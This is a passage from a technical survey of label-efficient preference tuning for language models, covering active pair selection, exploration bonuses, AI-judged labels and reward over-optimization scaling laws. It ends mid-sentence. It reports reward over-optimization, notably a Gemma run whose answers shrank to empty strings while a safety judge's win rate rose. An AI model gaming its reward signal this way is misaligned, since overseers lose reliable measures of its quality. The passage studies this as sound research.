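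The Llama 3 8B win rates come from single runs and could easily be off by a point or two. On Qwen, the win rates for SEA and AERO are averages of three runs, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.4 points. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO's final lead over SEA was too small to matter. Still, the baseline already used fresh answers and judgments, and the final judge was not used in training. The results therefore make it more plausible that a good part of the DeepMind saving comes from choosing pairs and would remain with a different judge. They provide no evidence about a factor of 1,000, and Singhal and colleagues also leave human feedback to future work.

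### Keeping the old comparisons

A team that starts a preference loop often has comparisons from an earlier model that are worth reusing. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines these with new ones. In each round, a person judges one new pair, and the model trains on all the new pairs so far and a random sample of the old ones. An extra term in the loss encourages the model to try answers unlike those it has already given.

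The old comparisons narrow the range of answers that new ones have to explore. Bose and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, combining the two takes fewer labels than any purely online or purely offline method. The old data can help even if it would produce a poor model by itself. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports that adding existing comparisons consistently improved online learning.

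Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that exploration methods which favor answers that might turn out well can, in bad cases, keep collecting comparisons that don't resolve the differences in reward that matter most for improving the model. They propose choosing comparisons that target those differences.

Old answers can be worth keeping too, if the model can't easily improve on them. In *OPTune*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that writing new answers took 72 percent of the time in their online DPO runs. Reusing the old answers for a random half of the prompts made the model much worse. Replacing only the lowest-scoring half of the answers gave about the same quality as replacing them all, and made training 1.27 to 1.56 times faster. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang,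 Wang and colleagues cut computing to a third by estimating which prompts would be useful and doing so before the model answered them. Both methods used a reward model to score the answers, so they reduced computing but not the number of human judgments.

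## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Active selection saves labels only if some comparisons improve the model more than others and a program can predict which ones. Some certainly do, but predicting which has proved difficult. Active Preference Learning, an early selection rule for DPO, matched random selection with about a third fewer labels in one of its first tests. When other researchers tried much the same rule on newer models in 2026, it did no better than random selection overall and sometimes much worse. The baseline in all this research is another way of collecting comparisons, not SFT on demonstrations.

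### What one comparison reveals

Suppose Ines picks draft B over draft A with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. Let $c$ be 1 if she picks B and 0 if she picks A. The log-probability of her choice, and its slope as the gap changes, are

$$\ell(\Delta) = c\log p + (1-c)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = c - p$$

The slope measures how strongly her choice favors a larger or smaller gap. It averages zero, and its variance is

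$$I(\Delta) = p(1-p)$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher information, which is a different measure from bits. After $n$ comparisons with the same gap, the estimated gap has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

| Chance that B wins | Score gap | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.16 | 25 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 44 |
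| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 404 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 4,004 |

When one draft is much better than the other, a few comparisons are enough to identify it. They give little information about the size of the gap, because Ines would pick B almost every time whether the gap was 5 or 7. Comparing near ties gives more information about the gap's size, but it takes many comparisons to identify the better draft. With a gap of 0.1, she picks the better draft 52.5 percent of the time, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons for the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero. But it hardly matters which of two such close emails the model learns to write.

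### Missing data and divided opinion

The information $p(1-p)$ does not account for what a reward model has already learned. The model may predict 50 percent because Ines has often chosen between "Best regards" and "Kind regards" and picked each half the time, or because she has never compared two drafts like the ones in front of her.

Let $v$ be the variance of the current estimate of a score gap. One more comparison reduces it to roughly

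$$v' \approx \frac{1}{1/v + p(1-p)}$$

If the variance $v$ is 4 for the untested pair, her next choice halves it to 2. If $v$ is 0.01 for the two sign-offs, her next choice reduces it only to 0.00998. A choice between an untested pair can also provide little information if one option is very likely to win. With $p=0.99$, the variance falls only from 4 to 3.85.

The same thing happens when people disagree. If half of a company's annotators like short answers and half like long ones, more labels will confirm the split but can't remove it. A rule that picks every pair with a predicted probability near 50 percent would keep requesting those labels. To avoid this, a program needs to estimate $v$ as well as $p$, for example by using the disagreement among reward heads, as in the Google DeepMind experiment.

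### Active Preference Learning

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, took a simpler approach that needs no reward model. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The current model writes two answers to each of several thousand prompts.
2. A program ranks the pairs and keeps the top 128.
3. GPT-4 judges those pairs.
4. DPO trains the original model again from the start, on all the labels collected so far.

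They tried two ways of ranking. One uses the model's entropy, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over its answers to a prompt, which is high when the model could answer in many ways. The other uses the margin $|s_\theta(x,y_1)-s_\theta(x,y_2)|$ between the DPO scores of the two answers. A combined rule filters prompts by entropy and then keeps the pairs with the largest margins.

Large margins mark the pairs about which the model is most confident, so this rule avoids near ties. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to catch confident mistakes, because DPO gives these the most weight. If the model gives B a 95 percent chance and Ines picks A, the pair has a weight of 0.95. If she picks B, it has a weight of 0.05. When the model's confidence is accurate, the average weight is

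$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

That is 0.095 for this pair and 0.5 for a predicted tie. By this measure, choosing pairs with large margins helps only if the model is wrong far more often than its confidence implies. In these experiments, the margin rule did find many confident mistakes. It probably also helped by skipping pairs of nearly identical answers, which have almost no margin.

The tests used two models of about 800 million parameters. One continued film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 also scored the finished models, and the team repeated every run nine times. On film reviews, the win rates against the starting model were as follows:

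| Labels | Random selection | Margin | Entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |

The model starts out identical to the reference, so every margin is zero at first, and the first 128 labels brought no real gain. With 512 labels, the combined rule did about as well as random selection with 768, a label-saving ratio of roughly 1.5. On summaries, the margin rule reached 60 percent with 512 labels, while random selection reached 56 percent. Random selection had gained only one point since 256 labels, so it is unclear how many it would have needed to reach 60 percent.

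### Experimental design

Other methods use the statistical theory of experimental design to choose comparisons that make estimates as precise as possible. D-optimal designs shrink the whole region of plausible reward-model parameters. G-optimal designs shrink the widest range of plausible values for any pair's score gap.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these criteria consider only how wide a range is and not whether it includes zero. Suppose a reward model has these estimates for two pairs of drafts:

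| Pair | Plausible score gap | Width | Half the width minus the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite draft and a rude one | 1 to 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Date first and reason first | −0.5 to 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A rule based on width would select the polite and rude drafts for comparison, although the polite one is already the clear winner. Zhao and Jun rank pairs by the last column, which is positive only while the winner is in doubt.

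They work out an example with $d$ unrelated score gaps, all equal to 1 except for a small one, $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their method needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ labels to find every winner, while a G-optimal method needs $d/\epsilon^2$ because it keeps collecting labels for all the pairs in turn. With 100 gaps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give 200 and 10,000 labels. The analysis assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and that no pair is exactly tied.

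For their main test, the researchers used public human comparisons from HH-RLHF. They kept a Gemma 2 model frozen and trained only a small scoring layer on top of it, in batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, their selection rule led to more accurate predictions of human choices than random selection and four other baselines. The D-optimal method did well early on but improved slowly after that, while choosing the comparisons predicted to be closest to ties started slowly and caught up. Scoring layers trained using the researchers' rule also tended to pick better answers from sets of eight, though some differences were within the margin of error.

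These are gains in a reward model at equal numbers of labels. The team didn't fine-tune a language model, and Zhao and Jun leave open how such gains would affect one. Correctly predicting the winner of every comparison may not be enough. Reinforcement learning maximizes average score, so a reward model's scores must also reflect whether politeness matters more to Ines than an early date.

### Preference variance

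Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. The language model writes five answers to a prompt, and an existing reward model predicts $p_{ij}$, the chance that answer $i$ would beat answer $j$. The preference variance of the prompt is

$$V(x) = \operatorname{avg}_{i\neq j}\big(p_{ij}-\tfrac12\big)^2 = \tfrac14 - \operatorname{avg}_{i\neq j}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

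A prompt scores highly if its answers differ greatly in quality. The score is based on variance across pairs of answers, whereas the Google DeepMind method uses variance across reward heads for a single pair.

The second form of the equation shows that prompts with the highest preference variance have the least Fisher information per comparison, if the reward model's predictions are right. The two measures serve different purposes. Fisher information measures how much a choice adds to an estimate of people's preferences. Guo and colleagues already have such an estimate and want labels that will change the language model. When two answers are equally good, chance decides the winner, and the updates largely cancel out.

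The size of the DPO update for a prompt is provably at most a constant times $V^{1/3}$, where $V$ is a variance computed from the language model's own DPO scores. Computing $V$ with a separate reward model adds error terms to the bound. A prompt with low variance therefore can't produce a large update, but one with high variance may still produce a small one.

The clearest test compared training on the highest-variance half of the prompts with training on a random half. The results are AlpacaEval 2.0 length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. With UltraFeedback prompts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.2 percent using the selected half and 34.9 percent using the random half. With Chatbot Arena prompts, the rates were 36.2 and 33.6 percent. For a Mistral model, selection raised the win rate by 0.2 points on UltraFeedback and 3.4 points on Chatbot Arena. The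 reward model supplied the labels in these runs.

In the best-known result, training Llama on the top 10 percent of UltraFeedback prompts, with the dataset's own labels, gave a raw win rate of 37.0 percent, while training on the full dataset peaked at 36.5 percent. That would be a label-saving ratio of about 10 over offline DPO on all the data, but there was no run on a random 10 percent, which might have done almost as well if the learning curve was nearly flat by then. The 10 percent also doesn't count the comparisons used to train the reward model. The paper calls UltraFeedback's labels human, but they came from GPT-4.

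### Exploration bonuses

No selection rule can help if the model almost never writes the answers people would like best. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that online DPO can fail for this reason. Their example has only two possible answers, and the reference model rarely writes the better one. With constant probability, every model that online DPO produces during roughly the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons performs well below the best possible model. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 comparisons.

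Their method, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)}(\theta) + \alpha\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)}$ is the DPO loss on comparison $i$, $\tilde y_i$ is an answer by the reference model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimizes the sum, so the new term makes the reference model's usual answers less probable and others more probable. Each comparison pairs an answer by the current model with one by the reference model, and the judge's choices show whether the new answers are good.

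XPO comes with a guarantee that enough comparisons will produce a nearly optimal model, even if the reference model rarely writes the best answers. The proof assumes the following:

- People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and scores lie within a fixed range.
- The best possible model is among those that training could produce.
- No candidate model makes any answer more than a fixed factor more or less probable than the reference model does.
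- A single mixture of answers could cover everything the candidate models are likely to write, so exploration can't go on turning up entirely new kinds of answer.
- Each update finds the exact minimum of the loss, which real training can't ensure.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the range of scores grows. If $R$ is the width of that range, the upper bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to $e^{4R}$, apart from smaller factors, so widening the range by one point multiplies the bound by about 55. This bound is for the worst case, and real training may need far fewer comparisons.

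In practice the gains were small. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of XPO on a Llama 3 8B model, with another model judging the answers. XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3 percent for three rounds of DPO without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, XPO scored 27.2 percent and DPO 24.9 percent. The researchers warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these scores by 3 to 4 points.

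### Why a weak opponent wastes labels

The exponential growth comes from $p(1-p)$, which shrinks like $e^{-\Delta}$ as the gap $\Delta$ grows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the solution is to choose better responses to compare against.

Suppose two of Ines's new drafts score 6 and 7 points above an old draft full of pleasantries. She would pick them over the old one 99.75 and 99.91 percent of the time. She would need to compare each new draft with the old one about 5,500 times for their win rates to differ by two standard errors. If she compared the new drafts directly, she would pick the better one 73 percent of the time, and about 15 comparisons would be enough to tell them apart.

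SE-POPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, therefore replaces the opponent as training goes on. In each stage of training, one answer comes from the current model and the other from a fixed opponent. The model at the end of the stage becomes the next opponent. The exploration bonus also changes, from favoring high estimated scores to favoring a high estimated win rate over the opponent.

A key step in the proof covers answers that score at most one point above the opponent's. Such an answer scores below the best one by at most $20R$ times the difference between their chances of beating the opponent. A small error in predicted choices can therefore cause an error in scores that grows at most in proportion to $R$, instead of $e^R$. Because the opponent improves at every stage, the number of labels in the guarantee grows as a power of the score range. The proof still assumes Bradley-Terry choices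 and a limited range of scores. Chen and colleagues also report better results than earlier online methods, both with and without exploration bonuses.

Li and Yan use an example with three possible answers to show that comparing new answers with those of a fixed reference model can work badly. The reference model nearly always writes a poor answer and seldom writes either of two good ones. New answers are therefore usually compared with the poor one and preferred, which doesn't show which good answer is better, possibly for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range. Drawing both answers from the current model can also fail if it stops producing the answer that most needs comparing. Li and Yan instead compare answers from two successive versions of the model. They prove that the total shortfall over time then depends only polynomially on the reward range and the number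 of possible answers, but their analysis covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on newer models. It used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on the tasks of avoiding harmful answers, being helpful and following general instructions. Each model first went through SFT on the preferred answers from 10,000 pairs, then through 625 steps of online DPO, with pairs chosen either at random or by a version of the rule from Active Preference Learning. The selection rule took the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest margins. Both methods used the same number of labels and updates, and the main results are averages over three runs.

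The judges were three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5. Of the reward models, DeBERTa is small and weak, while Skywork and Beaver are stronger, and Beaver specializes in safety. The judge that labeled the training pairs also scored the finished model against its SFT version. As a check, the researchers measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

Active selection brought no consistent gain. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Many of the differences are well within the variation between runs, but some are large:

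| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
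| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The two Gemma rows give the strongest evidence for active selection. Random selection lost 10 to 12 points of benchmark accuracy on average, while active selection lost almost nothing. But the random runs varied widely. With the Beaver judge, their standard deviation was 15.9 points, about what would result if one run lost roughly 30 points and the other two lost none. According to Oh and colleagues, active selection may stabilize training in such fragile settings. In the last row, however, active selection collapsed and random selection did well. With only three runs each, one unlucky run can produce either result.

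Some models also got much worse in other ways while their win rates were high. On harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, Qwen3-1.7B won 98 percent of its comparisons after random selection, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. After active selection, it won 97 percent and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points. In one Gemma run with the Beaver judge, the researchers tracked the answers to 16 prompts. The average length fell from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps, and by step 500 every answer was empty. Meanwhile, the win rate rose from 50 to over 70 percent. An empty answer can't be harmful, so a safety judge may well prefer it. This is reward over-optimization, and choosing different pairs for the same judge doesn't remove the cause.

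Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random selection, with one cycle of choosing pairs and training on them taking 180.93 seconds instead of 8.95. The extra time is a strong objection when a model supplies cheap labels, but a much weaker one when people supply them. If a graphics processor rents for $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost 19 cents, less than the 30 cents that the *AlpacaFarm* team paid for one human comparison. Active selection would then save money if it avoided just one human label per cycle, but these results give little reason to expect that it would.

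### Reconciling the results

These findings seem to clash with the large saving in the Google DeepMind experiment, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Google DeepMind | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How a pair is chosen | Disagreement among 100 reward heads | Entropy of the prompt, then the largest margin |
| What the labels train | A separate reward model, which trains the language model | The language model directly |
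| Judge | One reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5 |
| Baseline for the main result | Offline preference tuning with 200,000 labels | The same online loop with random pairs |

Different baselines explain part of the difference. The DeepMind factor of 10 includes the benefit of fresh answers, while Oh and colleagues compared two methods that both had fresh answers. But choosing pairs by uncertainty also improved on random pairs within the DeepMind online loop, so the baseline can't explain all of it.

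The most important difference seems to be how the methods estimate uncertainty. Oh and colleagues call their rule uncertainty-based, but its last step picks the pairs that the model is surest about. A margin can't show whether that confidence comes from many similar labels or from none. Disagreement among reward heads is meant to show this. In the AERO experiments, the methods with reward heads also needed far fewer judgments than online DPO with random pairs, although they trained on extra labels from the heads.

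A separate reward model may add to the benefit, because one well-chosen label can improve the model's scores for many later answers. DPO uses each label only to train on its own pair.

The number of labels could explain why the margin rule worked in 2024 and not in 2026. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels and small, older models, which were often confidently wrong. As a model learns, its large margins become more accurate and it learns less from those pairs. Measuring only at the end can also hide an efficiency gain, because one method may reach the same final win rate much sooner than the other. But that can't explain the cases where random selection finished 20 points ahead.

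The results also depend on the judge. In the harmlessness tests, selection had the higher average win rate for all three models with the Beaver judge, but for none with GPT-5-mini. A selection rule that does well with one judge may only be finding pairs that expose that judge's quirks.

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would start from a single SFT model and compare three selection rules: random pairs, largest margins and greatest disagreement among reward heads. Each rule would be tested with DPO and with a separate reward model, using each of two training judges in turn. That makes twelve arms, or 60 runs with five random seeds per arm. Each run would be evaluated after, say, 500, 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000 labels, both by human judges who took no part in training and on standard benchmarks.

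If the uncertainty estimate is what matters, the reward heads should beat random selection with or without a separate reward model. If they help only with a separate reward model, then that model is what matters. Gains that appear at 500 labels and vanish by 20,000 would suggest that the effect depends on the label count. If the rules rank differently under the two training judges, that would suggest it depends on the judge. Further SFT of the same starting model on 500 to 20,000 new demonstrations would add the baseline that all these studies lack.

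## Replacing human judgments with model judgments

Even a well-chosen comparison takes a person's time, so another way to save human labels is to let a model make most of the comparisons. In a 2023 experiment, people liked the results of training on model judgments about as much as those of training on human judgments. More recent methods reportedly match the results of training on a full set of human comparisons while using 6 to 30 percent of it. These savings are relative to preference tuning on human labels, not SFT. A judge model trained on one batch of labels can guide only a limited amount of training.

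Most of these methods follow some version of the same procedure. Ines could use it like this:

1. She judges 100 pairs of drafts, or describes what she likes in an email.
2. A judge model learns from her choices, or receives the description in its prompt.
3. The judge compares 5,000 more pairs.
4. The email model trains on the judge's choices.
5. Ines checks the pairs on which the judge is most likely to be wrong, and the judge learns from her corrections.

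At twenty seconds each, her first hundred choices take 33 minutes. Judging all 5,000 pairs herself would take almost 28 hours.

### A ready-made judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) usually relies on a written description and leaves out the corrections. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic first tried it in 2022 with a mix of human and model judgments, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* then compared the two kinds directly. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general Google model. It read a post and two summaries, explained its reasoning and gave a probability that each summary was the better one. The researchers asked twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because models tend to favor one position. They trained one reward model on these probabilities and another on human comparisons, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human raters scored the results:

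| | Trained on model judgments | Trained on human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless answers (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Both methods started from the SFT model, so model judgments improved on SFT without new human labels for training. However, the researchers had chosen the judge's prompts by checking them against 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons per task. They also did not give the SFT baseline extra demonstrations to match the effort behind the human comparisons.

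Larger judges agreed with people more often. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with them 78 percent of the time and the smallest 63 percent. A model trained on the smallest judge's choices still beat the SFT model 68 percent of the time. That rose to 74 percent when the same judge scored new answers directly during training, with no reward model in between. The researchers suspect that the reward model lost some of the judge's knowledge and went stale because it had learned only from the starting model's answers.

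### A model that judges itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write and judge answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring an answer out of five, built from human rankings. In each DPO round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

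GPT-4 compared each version with a model trained by SFT on the 3,200 answers alone:

| Model | Wins against SFT | Losses against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with the scoring examples added | about 31% | about 31% |
| After one round of self-judged pairs | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| After two rounds | 62.5% | 9.8% |

The model in the first row had already learned from all the human labels the later models used, so the later gains required no further human answers or judgments. This makes the comparison a fair test against SFT on the same human effort. Agreement between the model's judgments and human rankings also improved, from 78.7 to 81.7 percent. But the model's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and judges tend to favor long answers, so the win rates probably overstate the improvement.

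### What rejected answers add

Yuan and colleagues also tried using only the good answers, adding 11,254 with a perfect score to the SFT data. The resulting model won 29 percent of its comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30 percent. No setting they tried made this approach work, although it used far more examples than the first round of DPO.

SFT changes the model very little when the judge gives most answers full marks. If a share $q$ of the model's answers to a prompt receives full marks, SFT on those answers ideally makes each of them $1/q$ times as probable, as in filtered self-training. Each becomes twice as probable if half of the answers receive full marks, but only 11 percent more probable if 90 percent do.

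The good answers can also contain faults. Suppose nine of Ines's ten drafts open with a pleasantry, and the judge gives full marks to the plain draft and four of the others. Four of the five SFT examples then contain the habit she wants to remove, and training makes every word of them more probable. If DPO pairs the plain draft with a rejected one, the pleasantry appears only in the rejected draft, so DPO trains the model against it.

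Training on good answers alone can still work, as filtered self-training did in math, where the check is exact and many attempts fail. The two approaches here also differed in more than the use of rejected answers, since one mixed new examples into SFT and the other ran DPO on a model that had finished SFT. Some of what the model learned from the rejected answers may have been just to avoid short answers.

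### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

A general judge makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so a little human checking could go a long way if a program can find them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this with a reward model:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. A program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support their labels.
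3. Labels at the top are probably right. At the very bottom, the scores firmly contradict the labels, so the program reverses them. People judge the doubtful pairs next to those.
4. A new reward model trains on the more reliable labels and several copies of each human one, and the cycle repeats.

On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6 percent of the 161,000 pairs raised accuracy on new pairs from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. Even if every label checked had been wrong, correcting 6 percent of the labels would have raised the share of correct labels to only about 81 percent, so most of the improvement must have come from the reward model applying the corrections to similar pairs. Without human labels, repeating the cycle left accuracy at about 75 percent.

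The final reward model then relabeled the whole dataset for DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results against the SFT model:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

This is a nominal label-saving ratio of 14 to 17 over offline DPO on human comparisons, but every experiment used cleaned labels in place of human annotators. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human comparisons, then reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions, a quarter of those in HH-RLHF and a fifth of those for summaries. Each targeted label therefore depended on the full dataset, and the labels followed patterns that a reward model had already learned. Real annotators are less consistent, so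 6 percent might not be enough.

The experiments also did not compare the method with SFT using the same amount of human effort. For HH-RLHF, the initial SFT model had been trained on the dataset's preferred answers, so it had already used the human choices that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

### Spreading 500 labels

The method in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) needs far fewer initial labels. As a language model reads an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Galatolo and Beloucif found that these numbers differ on average between preferred and rejected answers, even in models with no fine-tuning. They train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to separate preferred from rejected answers in 500 human-judged pairs. The probe then labels up to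 50,000 more pairs for DPO or a similar method.

On HH-RLHF, the probe agreed with the human labels 57 to 62 percent of the time, while human annotators agree with one another about 63 percent of the time. At 60 percent agreement, 50,000 probe labels include 30,000 right and 20,000 wrong. If the errors are random, the wrong labels cancel 20,000 of the right ones, leaving the effect of 10,000 correct labels. The probe's labels still contain no more information about the annotators than the 500 labels it was trained on, which is at most 500 bits. Any further benefit comes from how the model already represents text.

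With the same 500 human labels, the researchers compared this method with DPO directly on those labels:

| Model | Probe method wins | Direct DPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% |

The comparison used 500 prompts, so only the first two leads are too large to be explained by chance. When direct DPO had 1,000 human labels, the probe method was still slightly ahead for four of the five models, but it was behind for all five when direct DPO had 2,500. This suggests that offline DPO needs 2 to 5 times as many human labels to match the probe method for most of these models. The researchers also tried as few as 10 labels, but performance started to improve only with more than 100.

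They report better results with IPO, a variant of DPO, which often matched training on 50,000 human labels. But IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in 12 of 15 tests, so this match is little evidence of the quality of the probe's labels. The only SFT baseline was the starting model, which had been trained on a general set of instructions. They did not train a model on demonstrations that would have taken as much effort to produce as the 500 comparisons.

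The same research gives a reason to doubt that off-the-shelf models can judge well for people with unusual preferences. Five models with up to 14 billion parameters did no better than chance at judging HH-RLHF pairs. On PRISM, a set of comparisons by people from many cultures, a pretrained model's activations differed between preferred and rejected answers, but the difference weakened after its developers tuned the model. If this holds more widely, preference tuning can make a model a worse judge for people whose preferences differ from those in its training.

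### Trusting a small judge when it is sure

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a very small judge, with 125 or 500 million parameters, on part of a human-labeled dataset. It labels the rest, and each pair counts in the DPO loss according to the judge's confidence:

$$C = 2p - 1$$

Here $p$ is the judge's probability for the answer it picked. A pair with $p = 0.55$ has a weight of 0.1, and one with $p = 0.95$ has a weight of 0.9. Pairs the judge is unsure about therefore have little influence, whereas Xu and colleagues would send them to people.

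With 20 percent of the human labels in HH-RLHF, the tuned model beat its SFT starting point 70.3 percent of the time. DPO with all the human labels beat its own SFT starting point 69.7 percent of the time. This suggests that the method needs about a fifth as many human labels as offline DPO, but the comparison rests on single runs scored by a reward model. The SFT starting points also differed, because each had trained on the answers preferred in its own set of labels. More convincingly, the method beat DPO with the same number of human labels at every split the researchers tried.

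The SFT starting point had trained on winners picked by the small judge, so it depended on the same human labels as the final model, and the final model's win rate shows a gain over SFT on those labels. But the SFT examples were existing answers from the dataset, and the experiment had no baseline in which people spent equal effort writing demonstrations. The budget is also large, since 20% of HH-RLHF is 34,000 comparisons, which would cost $10,200 at the 30 cents per comparison that the *AlpacaFarm* team paid.

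### When scores rise and quality falls

Training against the same judge for too long leads to reward over-optimization, which Stiennon and colleagues saw in summaries and which led one safety judge to reward empty answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured its course. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As a language model trained against a small one, its true gain, according to the gold model, followed

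$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly exploiting the judge's mistakes cancels them. Setting the slope to zero gives the best place to stop:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

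The whole gain is gone at $e$ (about 2.7) times this distance. The small reward model's own score continues to rise, so it can't be used to detect the loss.

More comparisons raised the peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same ones made no difference. DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and related methods.

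### How many rounds one batch can support

Each round of a preference loop moves the model further from its starting point. If the judge never gets new human labels, all the rounds have to share the distance $d^*$. Gao and colleagues also worked out what happens when people label a new batch before each of $k$ rounds. They assumed that distances add up and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, which gives

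$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 0.3 and $\beta$ be 0.1, and let each round move the model by a distance of 2:

| Rounds | True gain, one batch of labels | True gain, a new batch every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

One batch supports about four rounds here, and the fourth adds almost nothing. Smaller steps would allow more rounds but would not raise the peak.

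The last column is too optimistic for long runs, as Gao and colleagues expected. In simulations with new labels each round, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank with each round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for improvement.

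Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting model satisfies

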